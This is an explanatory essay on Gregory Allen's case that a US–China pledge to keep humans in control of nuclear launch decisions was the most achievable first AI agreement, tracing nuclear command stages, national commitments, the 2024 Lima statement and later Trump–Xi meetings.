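# Gregory Allen's case for a US–China agreement on AI in nuclear command and control

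## What would it mean to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors and links a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and send or withhold the order. Computers have run parts of it for decades. As artificial intelligence (AI) spreads through the armed forces of the nuclear powers, governments and outside experts disagree about which parts of NC3 it should stay out of, but most agree that a person, not a machine, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that principle together in Lima on 16 November 2024.

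Gregory Allen, an American specialist in AI policy, argued that a promise of this kind was the most achievable first AI agreement between the United States and China. He had been director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, where he frequently held diplomatic meetings with foreign governments, according to *Gregory C. Allen* (2023), a biography from the US congressional commission on China (USCC). In 2022 he joined the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and later directed its Wadhwani AI Center. He announced his departure on CSIS's *The AI Policy Podcast* on 16 April 2026, by which time he was a senior adviser there and Aalok Mehta was the director. CSIS's notice of the episode does not mention a new post.

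### From detection to launch

No known nuclear power has a literal button. In every known case, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a 2025 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, the national leader gives an order and a human chain of command carries it to the people who launch the weapons. The same chain exists to stop a launch that nobody with authority has ordered. The time available varies enormously. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, puts it at mere minutes for a leader who means to fire before the incoming missiles land, which strategists call launch on warning, and at days or weeks in some slower crises. (Jack Shanahan is a retired US Air Force general and was the first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.)

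The first step is detection, in which satellites and radars pick up signs of a launch and software turns the signals into something an operator can read. AI could work through far more of this data than people can and flag unusual activity sooner. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, acknowledges that this might give leaders more time to respond.

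Officers then have to assess whether the signals show an attack, how large it is, and where it came from. AI could combine readings from many sensors into a single judgement. But it would have little data to train on, because there have been few real nuclear crises and states guard the data they have. In *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability in the Trump 2.0 Era*, Mennesson and Harjani of RSIS (2025) warn that such a system might mistake space debris or a routine rocket launch for a hostile act.

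Advice to the leader draws on work that staffs did long before the crisis. In the United States, Strategic Command and the combatant commands choose and vet targets in advance, and the secretary of defense approves the plans. AI could work out flight paths for cruise missiles or, once a crisis has begun, draw up courses of action for commanders. Language models could also affect the advice indirectly, if someone uses one to draft an intelligence assessment that later goes into a nuclear briefing. Shanahan wants national security leaders to require explicit disclosure whenever that happens.

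In the United States, the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. In India, only the political council of the Nuclear Command Authority can authorise their use. Bringing AI into this step would mean letting a machine make that decision.

The order then has to reach the crews who would carry it out. They must be able to authenticate it, meaning verify that it came from someone entitled to give it, and the communication links must work during an attack. AI could help defend these networks against intruders, but a faulty or corrupted AI system might in principle delay a real order or pass on a false one.

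The last step is launch, when crews carry out the order. Automation could replace some or all of them. Su and colleagues write that, as of October 2025, it was generally believed that no autonomous nuclear weapon system was in operation, although they note that Russia is allegedly developing one, the Poseidon underwater vehicle.

A lot of ordinary work surrounds this sequence, such as predicting which missile parts are about to fail. Even auto-complete in a staff officer's word processor is a use of AI in nuclear command, and nobody objects to it. It is also hard to say where NC3 ends. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, by Shanahan's count, and many more networks and sensors outside NC3 feed into them.

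### Launching, recommending and filtering

Much public worry concerns AI with the authority to launch nuclear weapons, which is the easiest use to describe and to forbid. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* treats the idea of handing the launch codes to a chatbot as a caricature, arguing that no one has seriously proposed letting a computer make the decision. But official rejections are not always absolute. In December 2024, the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces called replacing a human in that decision "currently impractical" (in Su and colleagues' translation), explaining that Russia had not yet fully studied the technology.

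When AI recommends an option, perhaps with a ranking or probability attached, a person can refuse it. How free they are to refuse depends on how much time and other information they have. People under pressure also tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias.

AI that filters warning data sorts signals, discards some, labels others and passes on the rest, without recommending any action. The leader may never learn that AI was involved. Shanahan's main concern is that AI in intelligence and conventional systems could shape a president's picture of events without anyone in the room knowing.

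Militaries are interested in using AI to recommend and filter. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making", while keeping it subordinate to human authority. Shanahan, who quotes this testimony, also wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. The two statements are consistent only if "directly" excludes the kind of decision support Cotton described. Mennesson and Harjani are less cautious, writing that both the United States and China have been exploring integration.

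### In the loop, on the loop, in control

A human is *in the loop* when a system cannot take a given step until a person approves it, and *on the loop* when the system proceeds by itself while a person watches and can step in. If the person does nothing, because they are asleep, confused or dead, a system with a human in the loop does not take the step, while a system with a human on the loop does.

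*Human control* is a broader term than *human in the loop* or *human on the loop*, and it has no agreed definition. Su and colleagues compared official positions and found that one government may use it to mean the first and another the second. No state has fully specified which actions must be left to humans. Diplomats have debated the phrase more in the talks on conventional autonomous weapons that began in 2014. In those talks, the International Committee of the Red Cross asked for significant human control over selecting and attacking targets. The Pentagon prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", partly because nobody can supervise a missile continuously from launch to impact. For nuclear weapons, the United States set itself the stricter standard of a human in the loop.

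Even that standard depends on where in the process the human is. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes a hypothetical system that turns raw satellite and radar data into a high-confidence recommendation for the leader, with no people involved along the way. If the leader approves it, a human in the loop has made the decision, but everything the leader knew about the attack came from the machine.

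A promise that applies only to the decision to launch rules out automatic launch, but a state could keep it while automating detection, assessment and advice before the decision, and much of the transmission of the order afterwards. The limits such a promise places on automation therefore depend on which steps it covers.

### American, British and French commitments

The United States had made a broad promise of its own two years before Lima. In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for every action "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to the warning and advice that precede a decision. It is unclear how much of that warning and advice is covered, because someone still has to decide which actions are critical.

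Britain and France had taken similar positions. In July 2022 they joined the United States in a working paper for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, pledging "human control and involvement" in the same range of actions, including those that inform a decision as well as those that execute it. Shanahan notes that the paper does not mention AI. Britain has separately promised to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, however it uses AI in its strategic systems, but this promise does not specify any steps. All three countries endorsed human control again in September 2024, in the Blueprint for Action from an international summit on military AI.

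By then, an attempt to get more states to adopt the pledge had failed. The United States included the sentence in a draft of its 2023 Political Declaration on military AI but removed it before publication. According to Su and colleagues, officials from states without nuclear weapons had objected, some because a rule about human control might seem to legitimise a human decision to use the weapons.

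On 24 October 2024, three weeks before Biden and Xi met in Lima, the White House issued the first US national security memorandum on AI. It called for the ability to test quickly whether AI models could create or worsen nuclear and radiological risks. A companion framework prohibited national security agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to informing or executing a president's decision about using nuclear weapons.

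It is uncertain how much of this still binds the Trump administration. Mennesson and Harjani reported in October 2025 that Trump had chosen to skip a new Nuclear Posture Review, which leaves the 2022 pledge neither replaced nor clearly endorsed. On 5 June 2026 he signed a new memorandum on AI in national security. In *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Liang (2026) reports that the memorandum orders the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. Liang does not report what became of the 2024 framework, so it would be unsafe to treat the framework's nuclear ban as current policy.

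Congress gave human control a firmer basis in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, which became law on 23 December 2024, five weeks after Lima. The provision, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, makes it US policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the validation of orders and "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. A positive action is one that somebody has to perform, so silence cannot count as consent. But the section uses the word "should" and carries no penalty. It protects the execution of a decision but does not mention the information behind it. In the same section, Congress welcomed AI as a way to strengthen the security of early warning networks and make planning more efficient.

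Congress may adopt a stricter rule. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the fiscal 2027 act that would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The draft left out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a week earlier, and Liang describes the House committee's version as sparer and more deferential to the Pentagon. Cooper and Burke (2026) record in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate's had not moved past committee. The American pledges that cover "informing" are executive documents, which a president can drop. The enacted statute and the Senate draft are narrower, covering only the decision or its execution.

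### Chinese practice

China's declared policy is never to use nuclear weapons first. Political control is highly centralised, and Xi chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Mennesson and Harjani think the concentration of power around him makes it uncertain how much influence remains with the nuclear scientists and engineers who argued for restraint in the past. They put the Chinese stockpile at about 600 warheads and the US stockpile at about 3,700.

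No first use bears on automation because a state that intends to absorb a strike and retaliate later does not need to assess its sensor data instantly. Firing back before the enemy's warheads land requires an immediate assessment and leaves a leader only minutes to decide. There are signs that China is moving toward this faster response. US officials say it may be pursuing launch on warning and cite its new missile silos as evidence. Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel of the Chinese Rocket Force, wrote in 2020 that China could react "within a few minutes" and retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed. Su and colleagues also describe a growing network of satellites and over-the-horizon radars, whose data probably comes together at joint theatre command posts. The US inference from silos and Yang's remark do not establish official policy, but launch on warning would require sensors like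 these.

It is not publicly known whether AI has any part in China's early warning effort. Su and colleagues found nothing that directly ties the two together. Lu Chuanying, formerly of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, has written that opaque AI in nuclear control systems would complicate decisions and create doubt in an emergency. Researchers at Tsinghua University have described Chinese and Russian fears that better American tracking of mobile launchers will threaten the two countries' ability to retaliate. That fear gives Beijing a reason to want faster warning, with or without AI. The Chinese government has published little, and its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 does not mention military uses.

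China and the United States even use the term NC3 differently. In China it refers mainly to the software and applications of command systems, according to Su and colleagues, while the American term covers the whole infrastructure for monitoring, planning, deciding and directing forces. Outsiders cannot tell what software handles a warning before it reaches Xi, or how far people check it on the way. China also has no obvious counterpart to the American, British and French pledges. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* lists the statement Xi made with Biden in Lima as China's entry in its comparison of national commitments.

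## Why did Allen think this was the most achievable first agreement?

Before Lima, China repeatedly declined American requests to talk about military AI. Allen disclosed two of those refusals in *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*, a commentary he wrote for CSIS in May 2022. While he was at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Defense Department twice asked the Chinese military to discuss reducing the risks of AI, and both times the Chinese side refused to allow the topic on the agenda.

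### Allen's own words

In one example from the commentary, a Chinese early warning system that uses AI falsely reports an American surprise attack, and China starts a war by retaliating. Allen thought talks on such risks were worth pursuing, and he wanted the Pentagon to hold them directly with the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The PLA belongs to the Communist Party, not to the government, so China's foreign ministry cannot speak for it with much authority, even though Xi leads both the party and the government.

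Allen was not hopeful, because China already earned praise abroad for its public calls for dialogue and the United States already published much about its own safeguards. He asked, "What incentive does China have to substantively engage?" The commentary does not propose a promise about nuclear launch decisions.

Allen discussed US–China talks again on his podcast on 8 February, 20 May and 3 June 2024. CSIS summarised each episode in a line or two that gave the topic but not his view. The phrase "most achievable" doesn't appear in the summaries or the commentary, so it is a paraphrase of his position, not a quotation.

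The reasoning behind that position is also a reconstruction. Five premises would support it:

- Neither government wants a machine to launch nuclear weapons.
- The promise costs little, because it matches what both governments already do.
- Nobody has to share technology or admit inspectors.
- The two governments can keep the promise apart from their disputes over chips and Taiwan.
- A first agreement makes later ones easier.

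A promise limited to the launch decision might not prevent the mistaken strike in Allen's 2022 example, because the error happens at the detection stage and a human leader could still order the strike. If Allen favoured such a promise as a first step, it was probably more because China might accept it than because it would remove the danger he had described.

### Would either government let a machine launch?

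Other specialists made this argument publicly. Joe Wang, a former State Department and National Security Council official, called nuclear command and control "the lowest-hanging fruit" in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023), adding that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree." Lyle Morris of the Asia Society Policy Institute used the same metaphor in *Artificial intelligence* (2023), a news report on the talks. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security called human control "a low bar to clear" in Keaten's *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva* (2024).

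Self-interest alone makes the premise plausible, because a leader who let a machine decide would give away the most closely held power in the state. Morris's interviewers also found no sign in Chinese expert papers of a rush to automate nuclear forces. The China scholar Oriana Skylar Mastro, cited by Asia Times, pointed out that people currently handle both the decision and the launch procedures, although automating parts of the process was under discussion. But she doubted that Biden and Xi would agree to talks on AI and nuclear arms.

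Her doubt makes sense because a government can share an aim but decline to announce it. In GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*, Eurasia Group analyst Alex Brideau said Washington was asking for public assurance, and did not think it was accusing China or Russia of planning to automate their nuclear command. Russia, whose relations with Washington had collapsed over Ukraine, might prefer to leave the matter ambiguous.

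The removal of the nuclear clause from the 2023 American political declaration is weak evidence about Beijing's position, though it seems to suggest that consensus would not be easy. Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, explained that the subject "requires much more discussion". But China had not joined the declaration, and the known objections came from states without nuclear weapons, whose consent the United States and China would not have needed in bilateral talks.

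### What would the promise cost?

An agreement required almost nothing new from the United States, which had made a broader promise in 2022. How much it required of China depended on the wording. The American formula also covers "informing" a decision, and China, which may be moving toward launch on warning, would have reason to avoid limits on its warning software. A promise that covered only the decision itself would restrict China much less.

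Even so, China did not agree when the Biden administration first hoped it would. In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, publicly suggested a rule requiring a human in the loop for the command, control and deployment of nuclear weapons. In November, days before Biden and Xi met at Woodside in California, Patrick, Magnier and Wang reported in *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons* that the two leaders were about to announce a pledge covering both drones and nuclear warheads. Biden and Xi announced only that experts would discuss the risks of AI. They did not set up formal talks on nuclear command, and Biden's aides said Sullivan would keep discussing it with Wang Yi, China's senior foreign policy official.

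Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* argued soon afterwards that China was not ready, perhaps partly because the United States had already bound itself and so had no concession to offer in return. It also suggested that "reactive devaluation", a bias that leads people to value a proposal less because an adversary made it, might play a role. Chinese officials might agree that machines should not control nuclear weapons and still distrust an American statement of that principle. The two governments had also held few direct conversations about military AI, which made even a nonbinding statement an ambitious goal.

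This resembles a question Allen raised about incentives 18 months earlier. Both sides can easily promise to keep doing what they already do, but that also gives them little reason to hurry.

In Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, published in January 2026, Sullivan granted that human control might sound like low-hanging fruit but wrote that with the Chinese government "there is no such thing". Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so by accepting it from Washington, Beijing would visibly depart from Moscow's position. He said the negotiation took more than a year. Sullivan has an interest in presenting the result as hard-won, but Julian Gewirtz, who was senior director for China at the National Security Council in the same White House, gives a similar account. He recalled in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing was at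 first unenthusiastic about even putting AI safety on the leaders' agenda.

The diplomacy of 2024 gives mixed evidence of how reluctant China was:

| Date | Event | What it suggests about China |
|---|---|---|
| 2 May | Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, invites China and Russia to match the US pledge | Little by itself |
| 14 May | US and Chinese officials meet in Geneva and announce no pledge | Weak evidence of reluctance, since the talks did not seek one |
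| June | China reportedly refuses the nuclear commitment | Direct evidence of reluctance |
| September | China does not endorse the Seoul Blueprint for Action | Ambiguous, since the text covers military AI in general |

Asia Financial's *US asks China to declare AI will never control its nuclear arms* reports that Dean told reporters Washington "would welcome a similar statement" from both countries. He called the commitment an important norm of responsible behaviour. But Arms Control Association's *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* reports that on 13 May a US spokesperson would not confirm that nuclear command would be a priority in Geneva.

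The Geneva meeting was a poor test of the idea. Harjani (2024), in *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks*, described a meeting of mid-level officials that was not aimed at any substantive outcome, and suggested human control of nuclear weapons as a subject for later rounds. White House official Tarun Chhabra and State Department envoy Seth Center led the American delegation, according to Watson's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). The Chinese co-chair was Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's North America department, according to Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). By Allen's reasoning in 2022, a foreign ministry official could not commit the PLA. Because Xi could, there is reason to think this promise was easier to get from a leaders' meeting than from a working group.

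China's absence from the Seoul blueprint has more than one possible explanation. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment had told Breaking Defense the year before that China often resists endorsing "responsible" military practices because it considers the word politically charged, and that its diplomacy aimed to counterbalance American efforts to set standards. A state with that policy might reject a long document on military AI but accept one sentence in it. The reported refusal in June is harder to dismiss, and *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (Nover, 2024) describes months of Chinese resistance before the leaders met in Lima.

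### Technology and inspection

The promise fit the limits Washington had set for the talks. TechCentral's *US, China to discuss AI risks amid nuclear war fears* (2024) reported that, before Geneva, US officials ruled out technical collaboration and stressed that American policies were not up for negotiation. One official told The Washington Times (2024) that the meeting would not focus on "any particular deliverables". Under those conditions, a statement of principle was feasible but a joint research programme was not. Neither country would learn anything about the other's models from such a statement.

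Compliance would be hard to verify. To check that no AI system takes part in a launch decision, inspectors would have to examine the software inside another country's nuclear command, which no government is likely to show to its main rival. Herbert Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that this difficulty makes international limits unlikely. His objection is strongest against a binding agreement. A political statement avoids the problem because it has no verification, but each side would then have to rely on the other's word.

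A nonbinding promise also avoids a domestic obstacle in the United States. Breaking Defense noted that US law arguably prevents a president from accepting a binding restriction of this kind without Congress. But trust remained a problem even for an informal agreement. Lawfare listed verification and low trust among the reasons the two states might take a while to reach even a shared view.

### Chip controls and Taiwan

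In October 2023 the United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. Two weeks later, at the AI Safety Summit in Britain, China's vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, said that all nations have the right to develop and use AI. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security took this as a reference to the chip restrictions. He told Henshall (2023), in *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, that American diplomats try to keep shared concerns such as climate and space debris separate from the wider rivalry between the two countries, and complain that China subordinates these concerns to it.

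Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative disagreed. The United States and the Soviet Union were on bad terms when they agreed on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and Trager saw no reason why the United States and China could not likewise cooperate on a shared interest. The treaty shows that rivals can make narrow agreements, but it mainly kept nuclear weapons from other countries, whereas a promise about human control applies to the two rivals' own forces.

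Disputes over Taiwan have interrupted US–China military diplomacy more than once. Beijing cut off several military channels in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited the island, and Biden and Xi later restored military communications at Woodside. In July 2024 China suspended arms control talks with Washington over American arms sales to Taiwan. Four months later, while the chip controls were still in force, Xi joined Biden in affirming human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The disputes could therefore stop official talks on related subjects without ruling out this promise.

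The promise was probably more achievable because it was narrow. On ChinaPower Podcast's *China’s Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, Allen said the Chinese military regards AI capabilities as foundational to the country's economic and military power. A commitment about who decides on nuclear use would leave nearly all of those capabilities unrestricted. Limits on training or owning advanced models would affect them directly and would be much harder to separate from a dispute about chips.

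### Would one agreement lead to another?

Sullivan's 2023 proposal relied on this premise. He suggested that China notify the other permanent members of the UN Security Council before testing ballistic missiles. Russia already had such arrangements with both the United States and China, which had none with each other. According to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*, even a fairly basic pact of this kind could lead to later agreements on crisis communication and on AI in nuclear command.

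Scharre and Michael Depp also wrote in War on the Rocks that China's agreement in 2024 was "a valuable first step", one they had argued for, and that much work remained. But after Geneva the two governments held no more formal talks on AI risk until they agreed in 2026 to restart them, according to AI Safety in China's *China, US launch AI dialogue*. This counts against a strong version of the premise, in which one success soon produces another, but counts less against a weaker version, because the American administration changed two months after Lima.

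### The easiest available agreement may still be hard

Allen thought this promise would be easier to obtain than any other first agreement on AI. China's refusals show that it was not easy to obtain, but they do not show that another agreement would have been easier.

Other possible agreements would have been harder to reach. The reported Woodside pledge would also have covered autonomous weapons, where Wang thought the two countries' interests became "a little murkier". China's definition of an autonomous weapon covers only systems that no human oversees and nobody can switch off. Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted calls for all five recognised nuclear-weapon states to discuss AI in nuclear command, but those talks would have included Russia, which opposed similar language.

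A more serious alternative was an exchange of civilian standards for testing AI. The Diplomat (2024) called this "politically achievable" and argued that leaving security out would allow a more candid negotiation, which is an advantage over a nuclear promise. But sharing test procedures comes closer to the technical collaboration that American officials had ruled out. It would also have required continuing work by both governments, while a nuclear promise needed only one sentence from their leaders.

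The nuclear promise could only be the first bilateral agreement on AI between the United States and China, because both had already signed the Bletchley Declaration with 27 other countries at the British summit in November 2023. That declaration committed them to cooperate in identifying and reducing AI risks.

Within that narrower comparison, the outcome supports Allen's ranking. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) judged the results of the bilateral talks modest and the nuclear statement the most significant of them. The ranking may not hold for later agreements. An expert panel in ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* rated renewed talks on nuclear risk highly for feasibility and value, but ChinaTalk recommended starting with chemical and biological threats, controls on AI models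 that could aid them, and misuse by non-state actors. Specialists can discuss these subjects technically, and the two governments' interests in them generally align.

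## What did Biden and Xi affirm in Lima, and what followed?

Biden and Xi met in Lima for about 90 minutes on 16 November 2024, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, when Biden had two months left in office. The White House (2024) wrote in its readout that day that they "affirmed the need" to keep "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese government's readout included the same point. According to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), China had never made this statement before.

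### What the sentence covers

The sentence does not mention AI. It is about AI only because of the paragraph around it, which starts with AI safety in general and ends with a call to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". Read alone, the sentence would apply to a simple automatic trigger as much as to a sophisticated AI system.

The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It leaves out the warning and advice that come before the decision, the transmission of the order afterwards, and any decision to stop. The promise in the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review was broader, as it also covered informing and executing a president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use.

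The United States also held itself to a stricter standard, at least in wording, than the one it shared with China. Its 2022 promise required a human in the loop, while the Lima readout uses the looser phrase *human control* and does not define it.

### Legal standing

Biden and Xi signed nothing on this subject in Lima, though people often describe the outcome as a signed agreement. Each government writes its own summary of a meeting, called a readout. NHPR's report that the two men "agreed" is fair in the everyday sense, but others have gone further. Andrew Forrest's Minderoo Foundation funds unofficial US–China talks on military AI. Two months after Lima, he spoke of an agreement to put a safe, human system in place for nuclear weapons, but the American readout does not mention any system.

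Unlike a treaty, which binds states because they intend it to, "affirmed the need" expresses a shared opinion and commits neither country to act. The statement has no definitions, means of verification or follow-up body. The same readout welcomes several channels between the two militaries, including defence policy talks and contacts between theatre commanders, but does not assign any of them to discuss human control.

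Either country could therefore abandon the principle without breaking a legal obligation. Doing so would probably be more politically damaging for China, because Xi made the statement personally and is still in office, whereas Biden left office in January 2025.

### How the principle reached the presidents

One route was a track-two dialogue, in which experts acting unofficially exchange ideas that may reach their governments. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run one on AI and national security since October 2019. The dialogue had met 11 times by January 2025. At a webinar that month, transcribed in the Brookings Institution's *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), participants described how it worked.

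The idea began at a forum at Tsinghua in July 2019, where Brookings staff approached a former Chinese vice foreign minister. The participants published nothing for the first few years, which let them speak more freely. Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos on how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, thought these were among the most useful documents the two teams exchanged. The memos made it harder for each country to believe that the other did not understand the dangers, a belief that would give both a reason to cut corners and deploy first.

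The teams also worked through imaginary crises. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of them, made sure that nobody could tell whether the country in the scenario was China or the United States. The first set included AI and nuclear use, and Schneider was surprised that the group could discuss them. In later games, Chinese and American experts played on the same team. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant, recalled that almost everyone kept returning to the need for a human in the loop.

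Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense who led the American delegation, said the dialogue had revealed a shared aim of keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions, and that Biden and Xi had then endorsed this principle. Forrest went beyond this sequence of events, crediting the endorsement to the glossary of AI terms that the two teams published in August 2024.

The glossary cannot explain the American position, since the United States made its own promise in 2022 and Sullivan publicly proposed a joint rule in June 2023. The dialogue more plausibly helped on the Chinese side. Qian Xiao, the Tsinghua center's deputy director, described a pool of nearly 30 Chinese experts who contributed to it, and thought academics should do preparatory work while governments were not ready to talk directly. But Qian also said that tension between the countries had limited progress. No speaker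 described how the idea reached Xi from these experts, and after five years on the project, participants have some reason to see its influence in the result.

Sullivan later described the other route, an official negotiation between the governments that lasted more than a year. In Lima he told reporters that the statement was an important first step in dealing with a long-term strategic risk. The two accounts are compatible, because experts could have shown that the subject was safe to discuss while officials worked on the wording. Neither account explains why China accepted the statement in November after reportedly refusing in June 2024.

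Several explanations are possible:

- **The wording was easier to accept.** Sullivan's 2023 proposal extended to nuclear command and control as well as use. The final sentence covers much less, so Washington may have settled for what Beijing would take.
- **Diplomacy on AI was already going well.** Each country had co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI at the UN General Assembly, and the American readout presents the Lima passage as building on this.
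- **Xi wanted a calm handover.** He said in Lima that China was ready to work with the incoming Trump administration. But a promise made to Biden was an odd way to win favour with his successor.

China seems unlikely to have agreed in exchange for looser chip controls. Xi complained about American export restrictions at the start of the meeting, and Biden's team was urging the next administration to keep them. Outsiders can only guess at China's actual reasons, because its leaders make such decisions in secret and the main accounts of the negotiation come from Sullivan and Gewirtz, who could see only the American side.

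### From South Korea to Washington

Trump and Xi held their first meeting of Trump's second term in South Korea in October 2025. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), presents the meeting as a trade deal. The first Chinese commitments it lists concern fentanyl ingredients, rare earths and retaliation against American chip companies. AI came up at least indirectly, because Trump said, according to Fortune (2025), that the two had discussed sales of computer chips and that China would talk to Nvidia about buying them. That discussion has no bearing on who controls nuclear weapons.

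Xi and Trump next met in Beijing in May 2026, where they set up a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment and began to speak of a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". In nuclear policy, *strategic stability* usually means that neither side has a reason to strike first. They apply the phrase to the whole relationship, including trade, so using it does not imply a nuclear commitment. China's later accounts of the Washington and Shenzhen meetings repeat the phrase without mentioning any promise about nuclear command.

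During Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September 2026, China and the United States agreed to establish an AI dialogue on risks and benefits, to hold its next exchange in November, and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Ministry of Foreign Affairs of the People's Republic of China's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists AI as the seventh item. The White House announced the same steps, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported, but called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI.

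China confirmed these steps in its own words, so they are better documented than most claims about US–China talks on AI. But the Chinese list mentions nuclear weapons only in connection with Iran, and its entry on the incident channel does not define an incident or mention military systems. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, spoke in very broad terms, telling reporters that the leaders had agreed to use the dialogue and to prevent the misuse of AI (The New Indian Express, *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties*, 2026).

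The Chinese list also says that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", but in September this was still a plan. Such a channel may matter more in a nuclear crisis than the AI dialogue, since officers could use it to ask about a suspicious signal whether or not AI had produced it. The list describes no signed document on AI either, so reports of a signed "safety pact" are wrong, or at least go well beyond the evidence. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) said the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the smaller steps worthwhile.

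### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the APEC summit. The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI [super intelligence] makes". He also put it more narrowly in the same interview, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Reuters reported the interview in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

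The first rule applies to any military decision, and the second only to the launch of a major operation. Bessent did not say what counts as major, and he does not run the armed forces. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the arrangement would work.

China has confirmed only something vaguer. Its readout, published by the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone as *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), quotes Xi as wanting the two countries to prevent the security risks of AI and keep it "always under human control". The sentence reports Xi's own remarks rather than a joint decision, and it doesn't mention military decisions or nuclear weapons. Trump's only comment on the subject in the readout is a phrase listing super intelligence among possible areas of cooperation.

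| Statement | What it covers | Role of humans | Names nuclear weapons? | Who stated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing a president's nuclear decision | In the loop | Yes | United States |
| Lima, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Control | Yes | Both governments |
| Bessent on Shenzhen, November 2026 | Military decisions, or major military operations | Involvement | No | United States |
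| Chinese readout from Shenzhen, November 2026 | AI in general | Control | No | China |

Bessent's version is broader than the Lima statement because it extends to conventional war, roughly as the pledge reported before the 2023 Woodside meeting would have. It would also cover a nuclear strike, which is a major military operation on any ordinary reading. But it is weaker because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it, and Bessent even refers in his first formulation to decisions that the machine makes. It would be unwise to rely heavily on the wording of a television interview or to treat the interview as proof that China has accepted a new rule.

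At a separate meeting in Shenzhen that day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a "Declaration toward Peace" that repeated Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 position that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, dismissed most of the declaration as self-serving. His summary of it also covers UN reform, fuel supplies and international courts, but not AI.

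The meeting also served Trump's more practical goal of replacing New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, which had expired in February 2026. He wanted the new treaty to include China, which has less reason to accept limits because its arsenal is far smaller than America's or Russia's. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, quoted in Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026), thought the meeting could at best start a process leading to sustained talks.

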